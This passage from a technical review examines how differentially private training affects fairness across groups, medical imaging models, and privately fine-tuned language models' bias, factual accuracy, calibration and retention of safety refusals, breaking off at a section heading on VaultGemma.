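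C/(bε) + (1/b) · Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C).

The first term comes from noise and is larger for small groups. At the same C and ε, it is about 12 times as large for the eights as for the twos. The second term is the average gradient length that clipping removes, so it depends on how long a group's gradients are and not directly on the group's size. This explains the census results, where men had longer gradients than women on the original versions of both data sets and lost more accuracy. A small group often has long gradients because the model has trained on few examples from it, but a large group can have them too if its members are hard to classify.

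Clipping also turns the average gradient toward the examples whose gradients it shortens least, so a step can make the model worse for the others. For example, a batch might have eight examples from group A, each with the gradient (1, 0), and two from group B, each with the gradient (−4, 3), which has length 5. With a clipping threshold of C = 1 and no noise, a small step against the average gradient changes each group's loss in proportion to the values in the last two rows of the table.

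| | Ordinary training | Clipping to length 1 | Dividing all gradients by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gradient in A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Each gradient in B | (−4, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Average | (0, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.12) | (0, 0.12) |
| Change in A's loss | 0 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Change in B's loss | −1.8 | +2.2 | −0.36 |

The ordinary step lowers group B's loss and leaves group A's unchanged, but the clipped step lowers A's loss and raises B's. A higher learning rate would only make B's loss rise faster. If the two groups' gradients pointed in similar directions, clipping would change the step's direction less, and both groups could still improve.

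Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, call this turn gradient misalignment and argue that it is the main cause of disparate impact. They tested this by training two models without noise on a version of MNIST with few eights. In the first, clipping changed the length of the average gradient but not its direction, and the model reached 99.0% accuracy on twos and 93.5% on eights. In the second, clipping changed the direction but not the length, and accuracy was 96.8% on twos and 84.1% on eights.

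They give noise a smaller role because random errors tend to cancel over many steps, whereas errors in direction accumulate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment fits this less well, since clipping alone lowered accuracy on the eights by 4 points and adding noise lowered it by another 16. The two findings are compatible if clipping does much of its harm by shortening a group's gradients to the point where the noise overwhelms them.

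### Changing how the algorithm clips

If unequal clipping causes the harm, a different clipping rule should reduce it. Xu and colleagues proposed DPSGD-F, which gives each group its own clipping limit and sets a higher one for groups with a larger share of gradients above a base limit. On the digits, the accuracy loss fell to 4.3 points for eights and 2.8 for twos. Every group keeps at least the stated privacy level, and groups with lower limits get stronger protection because the method scales the noise to the highest limit.

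DPSGD-F requires a group label for each training example, and the law sometimes forbids collecting that information. For example, US credit law bars lenders from collecting demographic information related to a credit transaction (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022, *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*).

Esipova and colleagues avoid the need for group labels by shrinking all gradients by the same factor, as in the last column of the table above, so the average keeps its direction. The factor depends on an upper limit, which the algorithm adjusts during training so that few gradients exceed it. The algorithm clips those that do. This method weakens the signal. In the example, the average gradient has a length of 0.12 instead of 0.65, while the noise stays the same.

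| | Without DP | DP-SGD | DP with uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twos | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Eights (rare) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Faces without glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Faces with glasses (rare) | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to classify gender. The value of ε was 5.90 for the digits and 2.49 for the faces. Compared with ordinary DP-SGD, uniform scaling raised accuracy for every group and narrowed the gaps, but the rare groups still lost more accuracy than the common ones. The ordinary DP-SGD models used C = 1, the setting that gave Xu and colleagues their worst result on eights, so uniform scaling's advantage over a well-tuned DP-SGD is probably smaller.

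Adaptive clipping adjusts the clipping threshold C during training. If C becomes very small, groups that are hard to classify have almost no influence on the model. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a lower limit on C and reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-performing class. The paper also notes that the formal bounds of group privacy are too loose to explain the losses that small groups suffer in practice. The unequal losses therefore depend on how an algorithm achieves privacy.

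### X-rays and hospital records

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) tested DP-SGD on 112,120 chest X-rays and on records of 21,877 intensive care stays. It measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

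| Task | Without DP | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from X-rays | 0.84 | 0.51 (ε ≈ 174,000) | 0.49 (ε = 0.84) |
| Death in intensive care, simple model | 0.82 | 0.76 (ε ≈ 350,000) | 0.60 (ε = 3.54) |
| Death in intensive care, neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 (ε ≈ 159,000) | 0.53 (ε = 2.65) |
| Stay longer than 3 days, simple model | 0.69 | 0.66 (ε ≈ 350,000) | 0.60 (ε = 3.54) |

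The accuracy losses were largest where positive cases were rare. Most patients survive, for example, and most X-rays don't show any given disease. Suriyakumar and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD in its existing form was not suited to health care.

The researchers found little change in the gaps between Black and white patients or between men and women on four standard measures of fairness. This is not reassuring, because a model that has learned almost nothing performs about equally badly for everyone, which is how the researchers explain the result. They therefore also estimated how much each group's training records raised or lowered the model's error on particular test patients. By this estimate, Black patients' records helped most in predicting Black patients' deaths when the model was trained without DP, but white patients' records helped most under strong privacy.

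The evidence for this shift is weak. For predictions about Black patients, the average helpful influence of Black patients' records fell from 0.44 to 0.12 but stayed positive, while that of white patients' records fell from 0.48 to −0.40. The influence varied between test patients by much more than these averages changed. The analysis also covered only the simple model, which had an AUC of 0.60 under strong privacy and so predicted poorly for both groups.

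Suriyakumar and colleagues also considered giving rare patients less privacy, as Feldman had suggested for smaller groups. They rejected the idea because it would force patients who already have reason to distrust hospitals to choose between worse care and exposure of their medical history.

### Pretraining, tuning and matched comparisons

The X-ray model failed almost completely even at ε ≈ 174,000, which offers no meaningful protection. This suggests that the failure came more from the training procedure than from the privacy requirement, and later results support this. Berrada and colleagues pretrained a network on 14 million public photographs of everyday things, then fine-tuned it privately on two other collections of chest X-rays.

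| AUC (%) | Without DP | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 224,000 X-rays | 89.97 | 89.24 | 86.34 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 377,000 X-rays | 81.14 | 79.53 | 76.40 |

Besides pretraining, they credit four changes: removing batch normalization, a common component that makes examples in a batch depend on each other and is incompatible with DP-SGD; using large batches of 4,096 images; tuning the amount of noise; and averaging the parameters during training. The earlier X-ray model was also pretrained on everyday photographs, so pretraining alone cannot explain the difference.

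They then compared each group's AUC with the population's, for groups defined by sex, age, race, insurance and combinations of these, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. At ε = 8, the gaps were not systematically larger than without DP. The change in the gap varied more for small groups, but averaged close to zero at every group size. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gap by age or insurance was smaller in the private models, while the largest gap by race or sex was somewhat larger.

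This is good evidence that private training need not widen gaps in AUC between the demographic groups in these collections, but AUC can fail to show differences that matter to patients. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so a model could rank the members of each group equally well and still miss more diagnoses in one group when a hospital applies the same cutoff to everyone. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) raises this concern about earlier work and examines whether gaps in AUC, accuracy, precision and other measures occur together. The privacy guarantee also applied to each X-ray rather than each patient, so patients with several X-rays have weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

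Berrada and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether private training harms some classes more than others or just lowers accuracy overall. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this time without pretraining the models. A private model reached 81% accuracy at ε = 8 and an ordinary one 93%, and the private model looked less fair because its worst classes lagged further behind. But when the researchers stopped the ordinary model's training early, at about 80% accuracy, its worst class did about as badly as the private model's. With balanced classes, the extra unfairness was therefore a sign of lower overall accuracy.

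When the number of cats in the training data was cut to a half or a quarter, the private model was still comparable to an ordinary model of similar overall accuracy. At a tenth, or about 500 cats, it identified no cats at all, although its overall accuracy was about 75%. Cars are easier to recognize, but when their number was cut to a tenth, the private model also did much worse on them than an ordinary model of the same overall accuracy. Private training can therefore harm accuracy on a very small group by more than the model's lower overall accuracy explains. The group size at which this begins depends on how hard the group is to classify, so the figure of 500 doesn't carry over to other data.

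Chance also affected these comparisons. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 models at each ε with different random seeds. Overall accuracy barely changed between models, but accuracy on individual classes varied so much that they could not always tell which class was worst. Some private models labeled too many cats as dogs, and others did the reverse. Non-private models with the same overall accuracy were much more consistent. A gap between classes in a single private model may therefore disappear when a developer retrains it. Averaging the parameters over training reduced this variation.

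### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Berrada and colleagues pretrained on photographs that look nothing like X-rays, which suggested that a hospital could use any large public image collection. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) tested this on five medical data sets with stronger privacy (ε of 1 or less). It measured how much private training lowered the AUC of the worst-performing age or sex group.

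| Starting point | Loss of AUC in the worst group |
|---|---|
| Medical images of the same kind, better of two versions | 5.9% |
| Medical images of the same kind, other version | 9.3% |
| Random parameters | 11.4% |
| DINOv3, a general image model | 15.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 17.7% |

Models that started from general photographs lost more accuracy than those that started from random parameters. They did not necessarily end up less accurate, because each loss is measured against a model trained without DP from the same starting point, and pretrained models usually have more accuracy to lose. Still, pretraining on general photographs does not reliably protect the worst-off patients when privacy is strong. In most combinations of data set and starting point, the worst-off patients were aged 70 or over. The gap between the best and worst age groups averaged 3.6% to 7.2%, compared with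 0.5% to 1.9% between men and women. Some of the age gap may exist without DP, since disease can be harder to identify in older patients.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis, tracing disparate impact to clipping, unequal group sizes and differences in how easily a network can learn each group's features. It also shows that private fine-tuning works less well the more the pretraining data's features differ from the private data's. Hospitals that treat rare conditions may not find similar public images for pretraining, though those that treat common ones often can.

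### Exact and approximate fairness

Other researchers have studied whether any algorithm can be both private and fair. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) proved that DP sometimes rules out exactly equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, even for an algorithm that knows the full data distribution. In a common version of this result, stated in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), no classifier that satisfies both equal opportunity and DP with δ = 0 can be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

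In rough outline, suppose a private algorithm produces a certain classifier with probability p on one data set. By group privacy, adding or removing 100 records at ε = 1 leaves a probability of at least p · e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times p. This is not zero, so the algorithm could produce the same classifier on any other data set. But any classifier that gives different answers to different people is unfair in some population, such as one where all the qualified members of one group get a yes and all those of the other get a no. An algorithm that must never produce an unfair classifier can therefore produce only classifiers that give everyone the same answer.

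The argument also applies if the algorithm may deviate from equality by up to a fixed amount, but no more. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proved an impossibility theorem of this kind. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) credits him with extending the result to any distribution and to approximately equal opportunity. It also shows that for some distributions, exactly equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy even without privacy, so the impossibility comes partly from requiring exact equality.

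The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability, because such an algorithm may occasionally produce an unfair classifier. Cummings and colleagues prove that private learners of this kind exist and give an efficient one. The proof of the theorem also fails when δ is positive, because an outcome that is possible on one data set can then have zero probability on another. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* presents two algorithms that use this weaker form of DP. One adjusts a classifier's decisions after training and needs to know each person's group when it makes a decision. The other is more complex but doesn't need to know the group at that point.

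Approximate fairness may still reduce overall accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, prove that when data have a long tail, a private algorithm with high overall accuracy cannot also be accurate on minority subpopulations, and that accepting lower overall accuracy can restore fairness. In one of Xu and colleagues' digit experiments, giving examples from smaller classes more weight equalized the accuracy losses for twos and eights at about 15 points each, but raised the overall loss from 10.8 to 15.0 points. But their group-specific clipping reduced the overall loss to 2.9 points and nearly equalized the losses for the two classes at the same ε, so the original DP-SGD model had been less accurate and less fair than it had to be at that level of privacy.

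## Language models fine-tuned privately: stereotypes, false statements and confidence

Developers who train a language model on private text usually start with a model pretrained on public text and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller data set. The pretrained model already has stereotypes, knowledge and sometimes trained behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. Clipping and noise weaken the influence of the new data, so a privately fine-tuned model may keep more of its old behavior, good or bad, than one fine-tuned without privacy protections. Experiments on stereotypes, facts and refusals mostly fit this pattern, but clipping can also make a model overconfident even when it learns its task fairly well.

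### Stereotypes in a small GPT-2 model

An early experiment seemed to show that fine-tuning with differential privacy (DP) makes language models more biased. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter compressed version of GPT-2, on Wikipedia text with and without DP. They gave the models 468 pairs of prompts that differed only in a gendered word, such as "The man should work as a" and "The woman should work as a", and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of each completion.

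| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 |
| ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 |

Their explanation is that text contains fewer non-stereotypical associations than stereotypical ones, and that DP makes the rarer ones harder to learn. But the gap grew as privacy weakened. If this were the only cause, the gap would have been widest at ε = 3 and then shrunk. Srivastava and colleagues describe a general decline in bias at higher ε, with occasional spikes, across six measures of gender bias. Their toxicity measure in that comparison averages the absolute difference within each pair of prompts, so it can behave differently from the gap between the two averages in the table.

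The gap also depends on how toxic the text is overall. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia made completions much less toxic for both genders, which limited how large the gap could be. Female prompts produced 1.9 times as much toxicity as male prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.8 times at ε = 3, 2.5 times at ε = 10 and 2.1 times at ε = 20. By this ratio, the model with the strongest privacy (ε = 3) was no more biased than the ordinary one.

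Even so, the private models' completions of female prompts were more toxic than the original model's. Failure to learn from Wikipedia cannot alone explain this, but poor training may. The researchers trained every model with the same learning rate and a small batch size of 16, settings that suit private training poorly. The private models had a perplexity of 30 to 35, against about 20 for the ordinary one, and sometimes produced nonsense in long completions. The researchers did not compare the private models with an ordinary model of equally high perplexity, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of privacy from that of a weak model.

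The pattern is clearer on a second test, StereoSet, a collection of sentences in which the choice of one word or phrase makes the sentence stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or meaningless. The researchers counted how often each model gave the stereotypical version a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, for stereotypes about race and religion. A model with no preference would score 50%.

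| Model | Stereotypical version preferred |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3% |
| ε = 3 | 60.1% |
| ε = 10 | 58.4% |
| ε = 20 | 58.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by 3.0 points. Private fine-tuning lowered it by 0.1 points at ε = 3, 1.8 at ε = 10 and 2.0 at ε = 20. This suggests that private fine-tuning preserved the model's existing bias without adding any. However, the differences are small. The researchers used 1,296 sentence sets from the collection, including some about gender, so 3 points correspond to fewer than 40 sets.

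In more recent evidence, the measured effect of DP on bias also depends on the test. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that DP reduced stereotyping when measured by comparing sentence probabilities, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to generated text, question answering or tabular data classification. A developer therefore can't use sentence probabilities to infer how a privately trained model will portray people in the text it generates.

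### Adding a copy of the data with the genders swapped

To explain the increase in bias, Srivastava and colleagues compared gradients on texts rich in female words with those on texts rich in male words. The texts rich in female words had larger gradients even in ordinary training, and private training widened the difference. Clipping removes more from larger gradients, so this result fits the mechanism that harmed rare groups in image classifiers.

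This explanation is unlikely to account for the rise in toxicity differences, because the change in gradients was so small. In a related experiment, the researchers changed male words to female ones in half of the training text and did the reverse in the other half. Gradients were 1.2% longer for the half with female words under ordinary training and 1.9% longer at ε = 50, while the average difference in toxicity within prompt pairs more than tripled, from 0.027 to 0.098.

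Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, works whatever the exact cause, because it removes the imbalance from the training data:

1. Make a list of gendered words and their counterparts. Theirs had 124 pairs.
2. Copy each training text and replace every listed word with its counterpart, so that "The man works as a doctor" gains a twin, "The woman works as a doctor".
3. Fine-tune on the originals and the copies together.

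In the experiment at ε = 50, augmentation lowered the toxicity difference from 0.098 to 0.065, reversing about half of the increase that DP had caused. Perplexity barely changed, so the improvement did not come from a generally better model. DP increased bias less when the researchers augmented a larger share of the data, with a correlation of −0.97 for the balance of male and female words, −0.73 for occupations, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for sentiment. Each correlation is based on only five shares, so all but the first could easily be due to chance.

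Augmentation helps a private model learn a rare association by adding records that contain it. But each text now enters training twice, so its privacy guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε under the group privacy rule, unless the developer clips the text and its altered copy as one unit. Word lists are also crude. The list in this experiment replaces "governor" with "matron", and Srivastava and colleagues point out that many social groups and biases have no single words that a program can swap.

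### New facts taught to GPT-J

If private fine-tuning preserves old behavior, it should also leave a model with outdated knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose public pretraining data contain nothing written after 2020. They collected 231 Wikipedia articles on science created after that year and 124 on AI, mostly about products that did not exist before 2020. Because private training needs a lot of data, they added 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, which were probably already in GPT-J's pretraining data.

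They included several articles about the same subject, such as three on the name DeepSeek, so that a private model could learn facts from more than one record. After fine-tuning, they measured accuracy with FactScore:

1. Give the model the title of an article and let it write the text.
2. Use a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to split the text into short claims, and filter out repetitions.
3. Have Llama check each claim against the real Wikipedia article.
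4. Compute the percentage of claims that the article supports.

If a model writes eleven claims about a product and the real article supports four of them, the score is 36%. The researchers averaged the scores over several generated texts per topic. They also tested 250 older articles that GPT-J had seen in pretraining but not in fine-tuning.

| Model | New AI topics | New science topics | Older topics |
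|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the new articles | 30.3% | 52.6% | not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with the new articles | 37.7% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| ε = 16, with the new articles | 33.8% | 53.6% | 29.5% |
| ε = 8, with the new articles | 31.6% | 53.5% | 30.6% |

On new topics, both private models produced more false statements than the ordinary model. The differences were statistically significant, except for the ε = 16 model on AI topics when the researchers weighted topics equally. On older topics, the models did not differ significantly, so the noise did not damage GPT-J's existing knowledge.

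Ramesh and colleagues call this a tradeoff between privacy and hallucination, meaning false statements that the training data do not support. Compared with the original GPT-J, the private models seem mainly to have failed to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI topics by 4.8 points, while private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 at ε = 16 and lowered it by 1.3 at ε = 8, which may be chance. The model in the table's second row is arguably a fairer baseline, since it had also been trained to write encyclopedia articles. The private models scored higher than that model, by 3.5 points at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8, so they probably did learn something from the new articles.

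A failure to learn still harms users, because a model that has learned nothing about a subject will write an article about it anyway. When prompted for an article on AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, the ordinary model correctly described it as a model but wrongly described its purpose as generating molecular structures. Both private models described AlphaEvolve as a video game. At ε = 16, the texts repeatedly mentioned two types of enemies, and at ε = 8 they kept naming the same invented studio.

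To measure how common such repetition was, the researchers grouped similar claims and counted the groups that recurred in at least two texts on the same topic. On AI topics, the ordinary model produced 0.49 recurring supported claims for each recurring unsupported one, compared with 0.34 for the private model at ε = 8 and 0.35 for the model not trained on the new articles. On science topics, the private model at ε = 8 and the model not trained on the articles also had nearly equal ratios, at 0.88 and 0.89. The researchers interpret the private model's lower ratio on AI topics as a sign that DP systematically shifts a model toward particular falsehoods, but a lack of information from the articles seems enough to explain the repetition.

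Human ratings of the private model's texts were lower than their FactScores. Five computer science students rated claims from the ordinary model and the private model at ε = 16. The researchers chose 15 AI articles on which both models had a FactScore of at least 50% and 15 on which both scored lower. In the higher-scoring group, the average truth rating was 0.51 for the ordinary model and 0.43 for the private one, and the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. In the lower-scoring group, the truth ratings were about equal, at 0.18 and 0.17, but the source supported 19% of the ordinary model's claims and 9% of the private model's. FactScore may therefore understate the loss of accuracy, although 30 articles are a small sample.

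Other results make the size of the loss uncertain. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B replaced Llama as the checker of the science claims, the gap between the ordinary model and the private model at ε = 8 was 1.7 points, and it disappeared when the models chose their words more randomly. The ordinary model also trained on batches of 8 texts, while the private models used batches of 4,096, so it made 512 times as many updates in each pass through the data. Some of the gap may therefore come from the private models making fewer updates. An ordinary model trained with large batches would have separated this effect from that of clipping and noise.

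A supplementary test produced the opposite result. When the researchers fine-tuned only on older articles, the private models scored higher on the new AI topics (36.7% at ε = 16 and 37.4% at ε = 8) than the ordinary model (32.7%). This could be because ordinary fine-tuning on irrelevant articles disturbs a model's existing knowledge more than private fine-tuning does. But two of the averages for science topics in the same set of results are too high to be consistent with the quartiles reported beside them, so these figures are less reliable than the main ones.

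### Overconfident classifiers

A false statement does less harm if the model assigns it a low probability, because software can then flag it or pass the question to a person. This requires calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right.

Researchers often measure the failure of calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

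| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.

In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that training with DP at ε = 8 worsened calibration, raising expected calibration error (ECE) on all seven tasks they tested. For four of the tasks, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to choose between two or three labels. For the other three, they trained classifiers on features from pretrained image models, using a different collection of photographs for each task. One might have expected DP to improve calibration, because it prevents a model from memorizing its training data, and memorization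 can make a model overconfident.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 |
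| Which dish is in the photograph? (Food101) | 82.5% | 75.8% | 0.035 | 0.154 |

The private language models gave nearly all their answers a confidence close to 1, including the wrong ones. Lower accuracy does not explain this. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training ordinary models early, so that their accuracy was within one percentage point of the private models', the gap in expected calibration error remained. Overfitting does not explain it either, because on QNLI the private model was about as badly calibrated on its training data as on new data.

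To find the cause, they separated the effects of clipping and noise. Fine-tuning on MNLI with noise but no clipping gave high accuracy and low expected calibration error. On artificial data with two features, raising the clipping limit from 0.1 to 10 at the same ε hardly affected accuracy but substantially improved calibration. On MNLI, a higher limit helped only slightly.

A model with one parameter illustrates how clipping can produce overconfidence. Suppose the model is trained on 100 examples that it cannot distinguish, 80 with the answer "yes" and 20 with the answer "no". Its parameter is the score that determines p, its confidence in "yes".

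- In ordinary training, each "yes" raises the score with a gradient of length 1 − p, and each "no" lowers it with a gradient of length p.
- The two sides balance when 80(1 − p) = 20p, which gives p = 0.8. The model is calibrated.
- With C = 0.1, clipping shortens each "no" gradient to 0.1, so together they amount to 20 × 0.1 = 2.
- The "yes" gradients balance this when 80(1 − p) = 2, which gives p = 0.975.

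The model still answers "yes" and is still right 80% of the time, but its confidence is now 97.5%. The exceptions have the largest gradients because the model gets them wrong, and clipping removes most of their corrective effect. With C = 0.5 the confidence would be 87.5%, and with C = 1 it would be 80% again. Real networks have many parameters, so the clipping limit at which the distortion disappears will differ.

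In the same regularization experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, three ordinary models on MNLI, including one trained for eight epochs, have the same ECE of 0.187, which is worse than the private model's 0.166. The figures may be identical because a single run was reported more than once. If that run is correct, ordinary training can also produce severe overconfidence when it goes on too long, and how bad DP looks depends on which ordinary model it is compared with.

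Developers can correct much of the problem after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a number T before they are converted to probabilities. If the score for "yes" is 4 higher than for "no", the model's confidence in "yes" is 98%. With T = 2, the difference falls to 2 and the confidence to 88%. The order of the answers does not change. Platt scaling is more flexible and applies a linear function to the scores, which can change the order.

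Both methods need labeled data to choose the correction, and those data may be private too. Zhang and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

1. Split the private data at random, with 90% for training and 10% for recalibration.
2. Fine-tune the model on the larger part with DP-SGD.
3. Learn the correction on the smaller part, also with DP-SGD at the same ε.

Each record is in only one part, so the whole procedure keeps the original ε. Across the seven tasks, the corrections reduced ECE by a factor of about 3.1 on average and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. On QNLI, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.092 with temperature scaling and to 0.031 with Platt scaling. Choosing T privately gave almost exactly the same result as choosing it without DP, probably because a single number is easy to learn despite noise.

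The corrections work less well on unfamiliar data. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, the private MNLI model had an accuracy of 52% and an ECE of 0.479, which temperature scaling lowered only to 0.354. ECE also pools everyone's data, so a model with a low ECE can still be overconfident about a small group. A developer would have to measure calibration separately for each group to detect this.

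### Flatter word distributions

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Ramesh and colleagues found that the privately fine-tuned GPT-J models spread this probability over more tokens than the ordinary model did, which looks like the opposite of overconfidence. The spread was wider at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

They measured the spread by the smallest number of tokens that together have 90% of the probability, and by the effective vocabulary size, e^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution. The effective vocabulary size is 2 if two tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, and about 3 if four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

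Their theoretical starting point is a result by Kalai and Vempala, which says roughly that

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts that appear once in training − miscalibration.

Miscalibration here means the distance between the model's whole distribution and the true frequencies of facts, which differs from ECE. A model that matches these frequencies must give some probability to facts missing from its training data. Because it cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, some of its output will be false. A model could avoid this by assigning too much probability to facts in its training data, and Miao and Kearns showed that duplicating some of those facts can reduce false statements in this way.

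Ramesh and colleagues used a simulation to compare the effects of duplicating facts in the training data and adding DP noise. They combined 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places into 25,000 possible statements and declared 2,000 of them true. They used 200 draws from the true statements to train a bigram model, which counts how often one word follows another and predicts the next word from these counts. The model then produced 3,000 statements. Duplicating facts modestly reduced the share of false statements, though not steadily. Adding random noise to all the counts, as DP requires, raised that share, and more noise raised it further.

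Each person appears in five training statements on average, so at least 20 of the 25 foods never follow that person's name. The researchers added noise to the counts from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 3/ε and set negative results to zero. At ε = 3, a count that was originally zero becomes 0.5 on average, because positive noise is kept and negative noise is replaced with zero. The 20 unseen foods together receive a count of about 10 from noise alone, compared with five real occurrences, so most of the probability goes to combinations that never appeared in the data.

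This simulation shows that noise can produce false statements, but it resembles the fine-tuning of GPT-J only loosely. It has no gradients or clipping, and it adds noise directly to counts, many of which are zero. The evidence from GPT-J itself is less direct. The private and ordinary models' sets of most likely tokens overlapped more on older topics (0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, at ε = 16) than on new ones (0.62). The researchers suggest that noise moves probability toward incorrect words on new topics. But the overlap would also be lower if only the ordinary model had learned the new facts, as the FactScore results indicate.

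A model can have a flat distribution and still be overconfident, because overconfidence means that its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model gives its preferred next token a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, while a private model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.5 and is right 30% of the time. The private model has the flatter distribution but is overconfident. Ramesh and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-J's token probabilities matched its accuracy.

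The two findings may also come from different parts of DP-SGD. With two or three labels, long training and a clipping limit of 0.1, RoBERTa could easily have become overconfident in the majority answer. The privately trained GPT-J had to choose among about 50,000 tokens, made few updates and stayed close to its starting point. The ordinary GPT-J moved much further and probably became more certain about the articles it trained on. Measuring ECE on the next-token predictions of the same GPT-J models would show which effect dominates in generated text. Even if temperature scaling corrected the probabilities and lowered the model's confidence in a false statement, it would not change which word ranks first or supply the missing fact.

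### Refusals after private fine-tuning

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless, according to earlier work reviewed in *GradShield* (2026). If a privately fine-tuned model stays closer to its starting point, it should still refuse more of these requests.

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) includes a direct test. The researchers fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, a chat model from Mistral, to summarize conversations from SAMSum, a data set of about 15,000 dialogues, some with cursing or harassment. They then sent it 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with or without a prompt telling it to behave safely. A separate model, Llama Guard, judged whether Mixtral had complied with the requests.

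| Safety prompt | Complied before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After private fine-tuning (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 64% | 48% |
| Short | 1% | 38% | 9% |
| Mistral's | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama's | 0% | 39% | 7% |

*The percentages are for harmful requests.*

Both kinds of fine-tuning weakened the refusals, but private fine-tuning weakened them much less. The private model rejected at most 2% of the harmless requests, so it was not simply refusing everything. The paper attributes the difference to DP limiting the influence of each unsafe conversation. That may be part of the reason, but the guarantee covers one record at a time, so many unsafe conversations can still change the model together.

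A simpler explanation is that private training changed the model less in every respect, as with DistilGPT2's StereoSet scores. If so, a model trained without privacy, but for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate, might keep just as many refusals. The experiment did not include such a model that summarized conversations as well as the private one, so it does not show whether private training has any advantage over gentler non-private training.

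The result may also depend on the model and the data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned several smaller models without DP and found that only one, Llama-1B, became more harmful on average. Two models with eight billion parameters ended up about as safe as they began, and Qwen-4B, which often gave harmful answers at first, became safer. Scores for the Qwen models fluctuated widely during training on two of the data sets. If ordinary fine-tuning does not weaken a model's refusals, private fine-tuning has no advantage in preserving them. In a case like Qwen-4B's, it might preserve harmful behavior that ordinary fine-tuning would have reduced.

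## VaultGemma, a language model trained privately from the start

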